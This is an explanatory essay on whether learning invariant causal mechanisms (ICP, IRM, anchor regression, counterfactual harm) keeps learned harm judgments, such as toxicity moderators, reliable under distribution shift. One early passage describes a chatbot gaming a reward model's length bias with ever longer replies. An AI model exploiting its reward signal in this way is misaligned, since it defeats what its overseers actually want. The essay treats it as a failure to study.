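# Can learning invariant causal mechanisms make harm avoidance robust to distribution shift?

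## How a learned harm judgment can fail when conditions change

Many computer systems now filter abuse out of comment sections, turn down dangerous requests or pick the safer of two possible replies. Most of them learn from a large number of examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless, adjusting their internal numbers until their answers agree with those labels. The resulting judgment can rest on cues that accompany harm in the examples but not elsewhere, so it can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) links failures under such shifts to malfunctions in self-driving systems, inappropriate chatbot responses and medical misdiagnoses.

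One proposed remedy, drawn from the study of cause and effect, is for developers to collect examples from several sources and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. They hope these relationships reflect causes and will therefore hold in places nobody has sampled. Researchers disagree about whether this can work for judgments of harm.

"Harm avoidance" covers two tasks: labelling texts as harmful or harmless, and choosing actions that do no harm. In the second task, the system's own behaviour changes the data, so it can cause a distribution shift even if nothing outside it changes. A chatbot, for example, may learn from a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes how this can fail. If raters often preferred detailed answers, the reward model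 may treat length as a sign of quality. The chatbot then produces longer and longer replies, of a kind the raters rarely saw, and the scores stop reflecting what people want. Most of the ideas below are easiest to see in labelling, which is the simpler case.

### A moderator that learned the wrong cue

Suppose a company trains a model to moderate comments on a forum where trolls keep attacking a minority group, so most comments that mention the group are abusive. The company then uses the model on a second forum, where members of the group chat about their jobs and weddings, and the model starts deleting their posts.

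*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. Human raters had marked 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles as toxic or not, "toxic" meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same rate held in training, Bayes' rule gives a comment with the word a 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, chance of being toxic. That is six times the average, so the word was a useful predictor of toxicity in this data.

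Ordinary training goes looking for good bets. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For every training example x with label y, a loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from the label, and training searches for the model with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula doesn't distinguish a feature that makes a comment abusive from one that merely appears in the same comments. Training favors any feature that lowers the average. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that learning systems often pick up the simplest associations that predict the labels. A single word is about as simple as an association gets, whereas abuse can be a threat, a sneer or a sarcastic compliment. Dixon and colleagues' network could use context, but its training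 data contained too few harmless mentions of these groups for mistakes on them to raise the average much.

A toy model from Zhao shows how this failure can happen. Each input has a core feature, which determines the label in every setting, and a shortcut feature, which matches the label with a probability p that depends on where the data come from. If p is 0.9 in training, a classifier that uses only the shortcut is right 90% of the time. In a setting where p is 0.1, the same classifier is wrong 90% of the time, even though the true rule has not changed.

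The problem persists in newer systems. Platforms are replacing Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used scoring service, with large language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight of the newer systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. The systems' agreement with raters from those communities ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though the test was a little unfair because WildGuard was designed for requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts. The audited systems also mostly date from 2024, and the audit doesn't show what each one learned from, so the errors can't be attributed specifically to distribution shift. But LlamaGuard 3, another of the eight, put reclaimed and hateful uses into largely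 the same hazard categories, as one would expect if its verdicts depended on the word alone.

### Environments, spurious correlations and mechanisms

An *environment* is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a forum, a hospital or a year. If X is the input and Y is the label, a shift between environments a and b means that P(X, Y) differs between them. Developers usually combine the data from all their sources and shuffle it. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which introduced the best-known invariance method, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that shuffling discards useful information. If mentions of the group come with abuse 90% of the time on one forum and 60% on another, the difference suggests that the link is unreliable, and mixing the data removes that evidence.

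A link of this kind, which helps in training but can vanish or reverse elsewhere, is called a *spurious correlation*. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, trace such links to two sources. One is a common cause. For example, a hostile news story may increase both mentions of a group and abuse on a forum. The other is selection, where the way examples get into the dataset creates the link. If the moderator's training set contains only comments that users reported, harmless mentions of the group will be scarce in it, however common they are on the site. Veitch and colleagues add that the analyst has to judge which links count as spurious in each application, because there is no formula for it.

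To say what should replace the bad cue, researchers use the language of causes. A *causal mechanism* is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. A *structural causal model* writes down one such process per variable, each with its own random noise, and an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. For the moderator a very small one will do:

mention of the group ← forum → attack → label

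The forum influences how often people mention the group and how often they attack someone. The attack influences the label the rater gives. The mention does not directly influence the label, but the two are still correlated because both depend on the forum. The label can be written as label = g(attack, noise), where g is the rater's way of judging.

Moving to a new forum amounts to replacing some of these equations and leaving the others alone, which the theory calls an *intervention*. People on the second forum mention the group for different reasons, so the equation for mentions changes, but the equation for the label stays the same. A predictor therefore stays accurate on the new forum if it relies on the attack, but not if it relies on the mention. The diagram is a simplification, because in real comments the words that name a group are often part of the attack, and the data has no clean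 "attack" column for a program to use.

### Three things that can change

Shifts differ in which part of the relation between X and Y they disturb.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | For the moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, P(X) | P(Y\|X) | People write about other things, but raters would judge any given comment as before |
| Label shift | the frequency of the label, P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Abuse becomes rarer, but abusive comments look the same as ever |
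| Concept shift | the relation, P(Y\|X) | nothing in particular | The same comment now gets a different label |

Label shift, here a change in the share of comments that are toxic, does more damage than it seems to. Dixon and colleagues' figures put the word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of non-toxic ones. If those rates stay fixed while the share of toxic comments falls from 9.6% to 2%, the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic drops from 58% to about 21%.

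Concept shift can come from a change in who labels the text, which can change P(Y|X) even when the text stays the same. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared raters from an LGBTQ pool with raters from a control pool. For the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", 80% of the control raters called it toxic and none of the LGBTQ raters did. For a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, all of the LGBTQ raters called it toxic and none of the control raters did.

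The moderator's failure can be classed as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what X is. If X is the whole comment, it is covariate shift, because "I am a gay man" was harmless on both forums but the first contained few sentences like it. If X is only the mention of the group, it is concept shift, because the relation between the mention and the label has changed. Invariance methods target this situation, in which the relation between cue and label changes while the relation between causes and label stays the same. Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of a valid environment, almost everything may vary, including the amount of noise in the label within limits, but the average label given its direct causes must stay the same.

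A change in P(Y) is tolerable if it comes through the causes, as when a forum has fewer attacks. Veitch and colleagues are stricter and hold P(Y) fixed in their guarantee, because a change in the base rate alters a predictor's error even without a spurious link. No method can handle an arbitrary change in how causes lead to labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, calls concept shift the hardest type for any system that learns from data, because the change happens outside the learning procedure.

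### Which way the arrow runs

In the diagram above, the text causes the label, but this is not true of every task. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so a program that recognises the digit predicts the cause from the effect. The paper calls this *anti-causal* prediction, and calls prediction from cause to effect *causal*.

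For text, whether a task is causal or anti-causal usually depends on whether the text or the label came first. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, classifies a task as causal if the text exists first and somebody then annotates it. It classifies guessing the sentiment of a review as anti-causal, since the reviewer's opinion came first and produced the words. By this rule, predicting raters' toxicity labels is a causal task. But if a platform defined harm as the writer's intention to hurt, the task would be anti-causal, even with the same comments as input. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that people who build language datasets record the direction for each example, so that later users can treat the two kinds differently.

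The causal direction indicates which part of the relation is likely to hold. In a causal task, Schölkopf and colleagues argue, a change in the distribution of inputs gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), because the mechanism does not depend on that distribution. In an anti-causal task, the stable part is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) changes whenever the frequency of the label does. Their warning about the causal case fits the moderator well. Even when P(Y|X) stays the same, a model trained on limited data may have learned a simple rule that works where examples were plentiful and fails where they were few.

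The causal direction also affects how to stop a moderator's scores from depending on the mention. Veitch and colleagues show that in the causal case, when a common cause links the mention to toxicity, the scores must have the same distribution for comments with and without the mention. In the anti-causal case, the distributions must match separately among toxic comments and among harmless ones. These two requirements generally conflict, so a developer who gets the direction wrong may discard useful information or fail to remove the cue.

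### What it means for a mechanism to be identifiable

Something is *identifiable* if the available data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer. If every comment in a training forum that mentions the group is an attack, and every attack mentions the group, then the rules "toxic if it mentions the group" and "toxic if it attacks someone" agree on every example. Even a million more comments from the same forum would not distinguish them. On the second forum, they disagree about every harmless mention. Zhao proves the general version in the same way, by taking a set of inputs that never occur in training and writing two labelling rules that are opposite on that set and match everywhere else. Any learner must produce the same model in both cases, so in at least one of them the model is wrong on that set.

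The data may also fail to identify the direction of a causal arrow. Schölkopf and colleagues note that with only two variables, and no restriction on how noise enters the model, a model in either direction can fit the data. If we assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, the model usually fits in only one direction, with exceptions such as a linear relation with Gaussian noise. For the moderator, data from another forum where mentions and attacks don't reliably occur together might resolve the ambiguity, if we also assume that raters judge attacks the same way on both forums.

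*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the intuition that causal mechanisms stay the same across environments. Advocates of invariance conclude that a harm judgment built on such mechanisms should keep working when conditions change. Defenders of ordinary training reply that if people label texts similarly everywhere, the relation between text and label is already stable, and a large model with enough varied data will drop false cues without any special method. Others hold that communities, raters and policies decide what counts as a social harm, so the relation itself changes and there is no fixed mechanism to learn.

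## The case for learning what stays the same across environments

Advocates of invariance start from the idea behind the moderator's diagram, that when one part of a system changes, the other parts usually keep working as before. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) justifies this by treating a causal mechanism as a property of the physical world that stays the same whatever inputs it receives.

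### One change at a time

Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, write the claim as a formula. The joint probability of the variables x₁ to x_D is a product with one factor for each variable:

p(x₁, …, x_D) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

Each factor is one mechanism, and an intervention replaces some of them. There are many other ways to factor the same probability, for example by conditioning causes on their effects. In those factorizations, a single change in the world generally alters several factors at once.

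Suppose raters on two forums label 90% of attacks toxic, and 5% of all other comments. Attacks make up 10% of comments on the first forum and 40% on the second. In a model that goes from cause (whether a comment is an attack) to effect (whether it is labelled toxic), only the share of attacks differs between the forums. In a model that goes from effect to cause, the share of comments labelled toxic rises from 13.5% to 39%, and the chance that a comment labelled toxic is an attack rises from 67% to 92%. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that these two quantities change together because both depend on the mechanism and on how common the cause is.

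According to Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, the economist Trygve Haavelmo understood in 1943 that the relation between a variable and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. It took another seventy years for researchers to work in the other direction and infer causes from stable relations. Bühlmann suggests that this approach became attractive only once they had datasets large enough to check for stability.

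### Invariant causal prediction

The method that made this inference practical is *invariant causal prediction*, or ICP, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced. It assumes that some set S* of the measured variables satisfies the same equation in every environment e:

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

Here μ is a constant, and γ* contains one coefficient per variable, with zeros for variables outside S*. The noise ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in S*. The inputs X can have any distribution. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself.

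Nobody knows S* in advance, so the procedure searches for it:

1. List every subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress Y on its variables and test whether the coefficients and the leftover errors are the same in all environments. A quick version fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of the errors in each environment with those in the others.
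3. Discard every subset that fails at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
4. Keep only the variables that appear in all the surviving subsets.

If the dataset in the moderator example had a column recording whether each comment is an attack, there would be four subsets of variables to test. The empty subset would fail because the share of toxic labels differs between the forums. "Mention" alone would fail because a mention goes with abuse much more often on the first forum. "Attack" alone would pass, and so would "attack and mention", since the mention adds no information once the attack is known. Attack is the only variable in both subsets that pass.

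The guarantee depends on step 4, even though that step looks wasteful. The true set S* passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection can't contain any variable outside S*. So with at least that probability, every variable that ICP returns belongs to S*. The researcher doesn't need to know what changed between environments or group the data very cleverly, but the grouping must not depend on Y or on anything Y causes. For example, sorting comments into "removed" and "kept" would break the method if moderators had removed comments because of their labels.

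ICP returns no causes when the data are uninformative. With a single environment, for example, the empty subset always passes, so the intersection is empty. Bühlmann describes another case, where the environment affects Y directly, as it would if one forum's raters were stricter. Given enough data and some technical assumptions, every subset then fails, and ICP again returns no causes. This is useful for judgments of harm, because a changed standard produces an empty answer instead of a wrong one, but only if the standard already varies within the training data.

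Peters and colleagues also prove that ICP can find all the causes of Y in some linear systems with Gaussian noise. Either a separate intervention on every variable except Y or a single extra environment that disturbs the noise in all of those variables at once is sufficient. Bühlmann calls these special cases, far from a complete account of when the causes can be found (discussed in a later section).

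ICP has had some success on real data. Bühlmann describes applying it to yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 samples from strains with a single gene deleted. The normal samples formed one environment and all the deletions the other. The task was to predict which deletions would strongly change the activity of which other genes. ICP found only eight significant effects, and six of them were correct when checked against deletions held out from the analysis. Apart from one other method based on invariance, the competing methods did no better than random guessing. However, eight effects is very few for 6,170 genes, and ICP had ready-made variables to work with, which it would not have with comments.

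### The worst-case guarantee

ICP looks for causes, whereas the developer of a moderator wants accurate predictions, and features that aren't causes can improve those. The argument for leaving them out anyway concerns the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider every possible environment in which Y depends on the variables in S* exactly as it did in training. Nearly everything else may differ. Let β* be the coefficients from a regression on S* alone, with zeros for all other variables. Their theorem is that

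β* ∈ arg min_β sup_P E_P[(Y − βᵀX)²]

where sup_P is the largest error over all those environments P. In other words, no linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error than β*, a property known as minimax optimality.

The proof for the linear case is short. The error of β* is σ², the variance of the noise, in every one of these environments, because neither the relation nor the noise changes. In an environment where the variables outside S* are pure noise, unrelated to Y, no predictor can beat β*. Any other predictor therefore has an error of at least σ² there, so its worst-case error can't be lower than that of β*.

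The result is stronger if the environments include interventions of any strength on every variable except Y. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Meinshausen that the causal predictor is then the only solution in the linear case. If another predictor gives some weight to a feature that isn't a cause of Y, an intervention can shift that feature far enough to make the error arbitrarily large.

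These strong conclusions need strong assumptions. A developer can test whether a relation holds across the training environments, but must assume that it will hold in the next one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they believe no nontrivial statement about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of this type. The direct causes of Y satisfy the assumption if nobody intervenes on Y. When Y is a harm judgment, this means that raters must judge in the same way, under the same policies, in every environment.

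Hidden variables are another danger. Müller and colleagues point out that if an unmeasured variable influences Y and also varies with the environment, there may be no invariant mechanism to find. A plausible example is whether a writer belongs to the group that a slur targets. This affects how readers take the word, differs between forums, and is often missing from the data.

The best choice of features also depends on how much environments can differ. The proof above allows almost any distribution for the unstable features. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies a narrower range, in which those features can change only in how they respond to their own causes. In that setting, using all the stable information is guaranteed to be optimal only if the causal graph meets a certain condition. Otherwise, a smaller set of stable features may perform better in the worst case.

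A predictor that does well in the worst case can still have mediocre average performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare an invariant predictor with ordinary training on pooled data, in a model with an extra feature Z = γY + noise, where γ differs between environments. If γ averages zero, pooling does no better than the invariant predictor on average over new environments, and usually does worse. If γ has a nonzero average and hardly varies, pooling can do better. For example, a word that signals abuse on nearly every forum may well be worth using as a feature, whether or not it causes anything.

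Some effects of Y can also be kept. Müller and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement of Y. If the measuring device works the same way in every environment, the measurement's relation to Y is stable and including it improves the prediction. For this reason, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues choose the subset with the lowest error among those that pass the invariance test. ICP's intersection can predict very poorly. If all the training environments are identical, it uses no features, while their method uses all of them.

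For developers who expect moderate changes, Bühlmann describes a compromise, *anchor regression*. It splits each prediction error into the average error of its environment and the remainder, then minimises

E[remainder²] + γ · E[(environment average)²]

The developer chooses the weight γ, which is unrelated to the coefficients above. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ penalises predictors that are systematically off in some environments. In a linear model, the sum equals the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and up to √γ times as large, so γ = 4 protects against shifts up to twice the size of those in training. This equality still holds when the environment affects Y directly or when there are hidden variables, but the coefficients may then no longer be causal.

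### Three variables

ICP needs ready-made variables, and the number of subsets it may have to test doubles with each one added. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn its own features inside a neural network, and they motivate it with a very small example:

X₁ ← N(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

N(0, σ²) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. For example, X₁ could be the hostility of a comment, Y the harm it does and X₂ the volume of complaints afterwards. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression can use either feature or both. The coefficient formulas below are from Arjovsky and colleagues, and the numbers follow from the equations.

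| Features used | Coefficients | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | X₁: 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | X₂: σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₁: 1/(σ² + 1); X₂: σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091; 0.909 | 0.048; 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is far less accurate in training than the other two because X₂ is almost a copy of Y. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/16 and X₂ a coefficient of 15/16.

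Suppose the complaint system then breaks and reports 100 for every comment. At σ² = 10, the rule based on X₁ still has an error of 10, while the pooled rule's error rises from about 0.9 to about 8,800. The pooled rule can also do worse after a smaller change. If the complaint system keeps working but σ² falls to 0.1, the error is 0.1 for the X₁ rule and 0.88 for the pooled rule.

Several other remedies fail on this example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the larger of the two training errors, instead of their average, amounts to reweighting the environments, and every weighting favours X₂. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in every environment fails because the distribution of X₁ changes. Even ICP rejects the correct set, because the errors left after regressing on X₁ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

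### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) drops the demand that the noise match. It asks for features on which one and the same classifier is best in every training environment:

min_{Φ, w} Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)  subject to  w ∈ arg min_{w̄} Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e

Φ is the representation, the part of the model that turns an input into features. The classifier w turns those features into an answer, and w∘Φ applies Φ and then w. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions, as in ordinary training. The constraint requires that, with Φ held fixed, retraining the classifier on any single environment would not lower the loss in that environment.

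In the three-variable example, a representation that keeps only X₁ meets the constraint because the best coefficient is 1 in both environments, while one that keeps only X₂ fails because the best coefficient differs between them. A representation that discards everything also meets the constraint, but the sum rules it out because a model that always gives the same answer has a large error. For the usual loss functions, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that the average of Y, given the features, be the same in every environment.

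The trouble is that each constraint contains a training problem of its own, which makes the whole thing very expensive to solve with a neural network. So Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty and call the result IRMv1:

min_Φ Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² )

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is just a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to w, written ∇_w, measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if all the predictions were scaled up or down slightly. If the gradient is zero, no small rescaling would reduce the error. The penalty is the square of this gradient, and λ sets its weight relative to the ordinary loss.

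The pooled rule from the previous example has a gradient of about +0.59 at σ² = 10, where slightly smaller predictions would be better, and about −0.59 at σ² = 20, where slightly larger ones would. Ordinary training adds the two environments together, so the gradients cancel and the rule looks optimal. IRMv1's penalty squares each gradient before adding them, so they can't cancel. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient can be zero in both environments only if b is zero. That leaves the X₁ rule and the rule that always predicts 0, and the X₁ rule has the lower error. But if the penalty's weight λ is below about 41, the pooled rule has a lower total loss than the X₁ rule because it fits the training data much better.

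For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments can imply invariance across all valid ones. The theorem allows inputs that mix causes and effects, so the causal variables don't have to be separated beforehand. It requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is more than 100 environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, where later work found serious failures, described in the section on identifiability.

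IRM did better in simulations than one would expect from the theorem. With ten-dimensional versions of X₁ and X₂ and only three training environments, it recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training or ICP in all eight variants tested, including some with a hidden common cause.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a related method, REx, which penalises differences in error between training environments instead of requiring the same classifier to be best in each. REx also gives some protection when only the inputs change, but it works badly when some environments are noisier than others, as in the example above, where the correct rule has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

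### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM famous uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave images of the digits 0 to 4 one label and images of 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time. Next they coloured each image red or green to match its label, except in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment, where the colour disagreed with the label.

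Colour is therefore a better cue than the digit's shape in training but badly misleading in the test, while shape is equally informative in both.

| Model | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy in test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a model trained without colour, and within about eight of the best attainable, although nothing in its training identified colour as the problem. In 2019 this was an impressive demonstration that a neural network could discard a dominant false cue using only the difference between two environments.

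The test was also built to suit the theory. The false cue is a single binary feature whose reliability differs between the training environments, while the relation between shape and label is exactly the same in all of them. Real comments don't have such a clean structure. The method also helps little when P(Y|X) is already the same everywhere and only the mix of inputs changes. As the REx paper notes, every predictor based on the full input then counts as invariant, so a search for invariance has nothing to remove.

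### Invariance as objectivity

Lopez-Paz, one of the four people who proposed IRM, defends the idea on philosophical grounds in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), arguing that invariance is what makes a fact objective. He criticizes the practice of training language models to make the text in their training data as probable as possible. He argues that an improbable claim can be true, since somebody wins the lottery every day, and that a lie can become probable if it is repeated a million times.

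Suppose the training data repeatedly stated that the capital of France is Berlin. Repeating the claim would then be correct by the standard the model was trained on. A person would want to hear the same thing from newspapers, encyclopedias, teachers and friends, and would dismiss the claim if one source kept repeating it while all the others disagreed. Lopez-Paz takes the general principle from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for example, the length of an object depends on who measures it, but the space-time interval, a certain combination of distance and time, does not, so physicists treat the interval as the objective quantity.

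IRM fits this account, with the environments as the transformations and the classifier that remains best in all of them as the invariant. The account also explains why low training error is a poor guide to the true relation. In the three-variable example, the true relation has at least ten times the error of the spurious ones.

It leaves open which transformations are admissible. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no recipe for choosing them, and follows Nozick in thinking that people discover them gradually, along with the facts. That is reasonable for physics but awkward for a moderator, because somebody has to decide whether a change of raters counts as a new environment or a new question. Lopez-Paz treats normative questions separately, as having no single objective core, and a later section considers whether questions about harm are among them.

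He also responds to the objection that scale makes all this unnecessary because a model with enough data would see every correlation under every condition. He argues that new environments keep appearing, so some part of any deployment will always lie outside the training data. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the problem will persist. IRM might still be no better than ordinary training at solving it.

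Lopez-Paz writes that there was limited empirical evidence that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was better than ordinary training. He attributes this to the labels, each of which carries only a few bits of information and leaves the mechanism badly underdetermined, and to the difficulty of the optimisation, which forced researchers to rely on approximations such as IRMv1. He now hopes for more from language models, because a written chain of reasoning provides much more to compare across contexts than a single label does.

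## The case that agents need causal models to avoid harm

The invariance methods in the previous section help a system predict a label, such as whether a comment is toxic. An *agent*, a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, also needs to know what its actions will change. Some researchers argue that an agent can't reliably avoid harm without a causal model, because whether an action is harmful depends on what would have happened without it. A related theorem implies that any agent that can cope with enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model.

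### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the predominant philosophical account, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To measure this they need a structural causal model of the situation, a utility function U that scores how well off the person is, and a *default action* ā to compare with. For a medicine, the default might be a placebo. If an agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the *counterfactual harm* is

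h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum covers every outcome y* that the same person might have had under the default. The probability is conditional on what actually happened to her, since a bad reaction to a drug may be evidence of how she would have fared without it. The maximum sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have been no better, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

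Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives an action's expected harm. Swapping the two utilities in h and averaging again gives its expected benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is slightly larger. Richens and colleagues propose maximising U − λh instead, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, each extra unit of harm has to bring at least two extra units of benefit.

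### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so its recovery rate is also 80%. The model assumes that neither the allergy nor resistance to treatment 1 has anything to do with whether a patient would have recovered untreated. For 1,000 patients, that gives:

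| | 500 who would have recovered untreated | 500 who would have died untreated | Recoveries | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 500 recover | 300 recover, 200 die | 800 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 400 recover, 100 die | 400 recover, 100 die | 800 | 100 |

With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 also has a larger benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, so the recovery rates are equal. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, which also ranks higher for any λ above zero.

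A clinical trial can't reveal the difference. It would show 50% recovery without treatment and 80% with either drug. The results would be the same if the allergy struck only patients who would have died anyway, in which case treatment 2 would harm nobody. A larger trial would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the patients who died would have recovered without treatment.

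Penalising risk can't replace penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages a client's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that subtracts any multiple of the variance from the expected return never chooses the guaranteed $10. It either invests more or cancels, because its objective doesn't separate market swings from losses the assistant causes. A harm-averse assistant takes the $10, but only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

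Richens and colleagues also apply the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the one with the best average result cuts expected harm by 90% and gives up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. But the model assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms is identical at every dose, so that part cancels out of the harm calculation. A trial that gives each patient a single dose can't test this assumption.

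### Shifts that outcome data cannot reveal

*Factual* objectives score only the action, the context and the outcome that occurred. They include ordinary losses, rewards and learned models of human feedback. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least the same expected utility and lower expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, there is a distribution shift in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can select a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains fully under the new conditions.

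The proof compares worlds that have the same outcome statistics. Suppose treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms nobody in one world, while in another the roles are reversed. All the recovery rates are the same, so J gives each treatment the same expected score in both worlds. An agent that prefers treatment 1 chooses wrongly in the second world, and one that prefers treatment 2 does so in the first. A tie also counts as a failure, because the agent may pick either. By contrast, an agent that maximises U − λh never selects a strictly harmful action in any world.

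The result needs only a mild condition on the utilities, that each action's best outcome is better than any other action's worst. But in the proof, the agent also chooses between options other than the default. The theorem would not apply to an objective that always rewarded the default action, since the default causes no harm by definition, but an agent with that objective would never do anything else.

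A more serious limitation is that the harm-averse agent succeeds because it has the correct causal model of whichever world it is in. Neither agent could have learned from outcome data which world it was in. The theorem shows that causal knowledge would be valuable, but not that a system can learn it from examples. It also does not show how often such shifts occur.

Some failures come from shifts that would show up in data. If untreated patients' symptoms became more erratic, and higher doses of aripiprazole steadied them, an agent whose objective penalises variance would choose a dose that does less good and more harm than the dose with the best average outcome.

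### What an agent must know to cope with shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it already copes with distribution shifts. They model the agent's environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a causal diagram with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its *regret* δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The shifts are *local interventions*, which fix a variable or transform its value in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and random mixtures of these.

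Their theorem is that if the regret is at most δ under every such shift, the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate network of everything that influences the utility. In the reconstruction P′, each probability is close to the true one:

|P′(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ) − P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error bound γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstruction may omit weak causal arrows. The paper also proves the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

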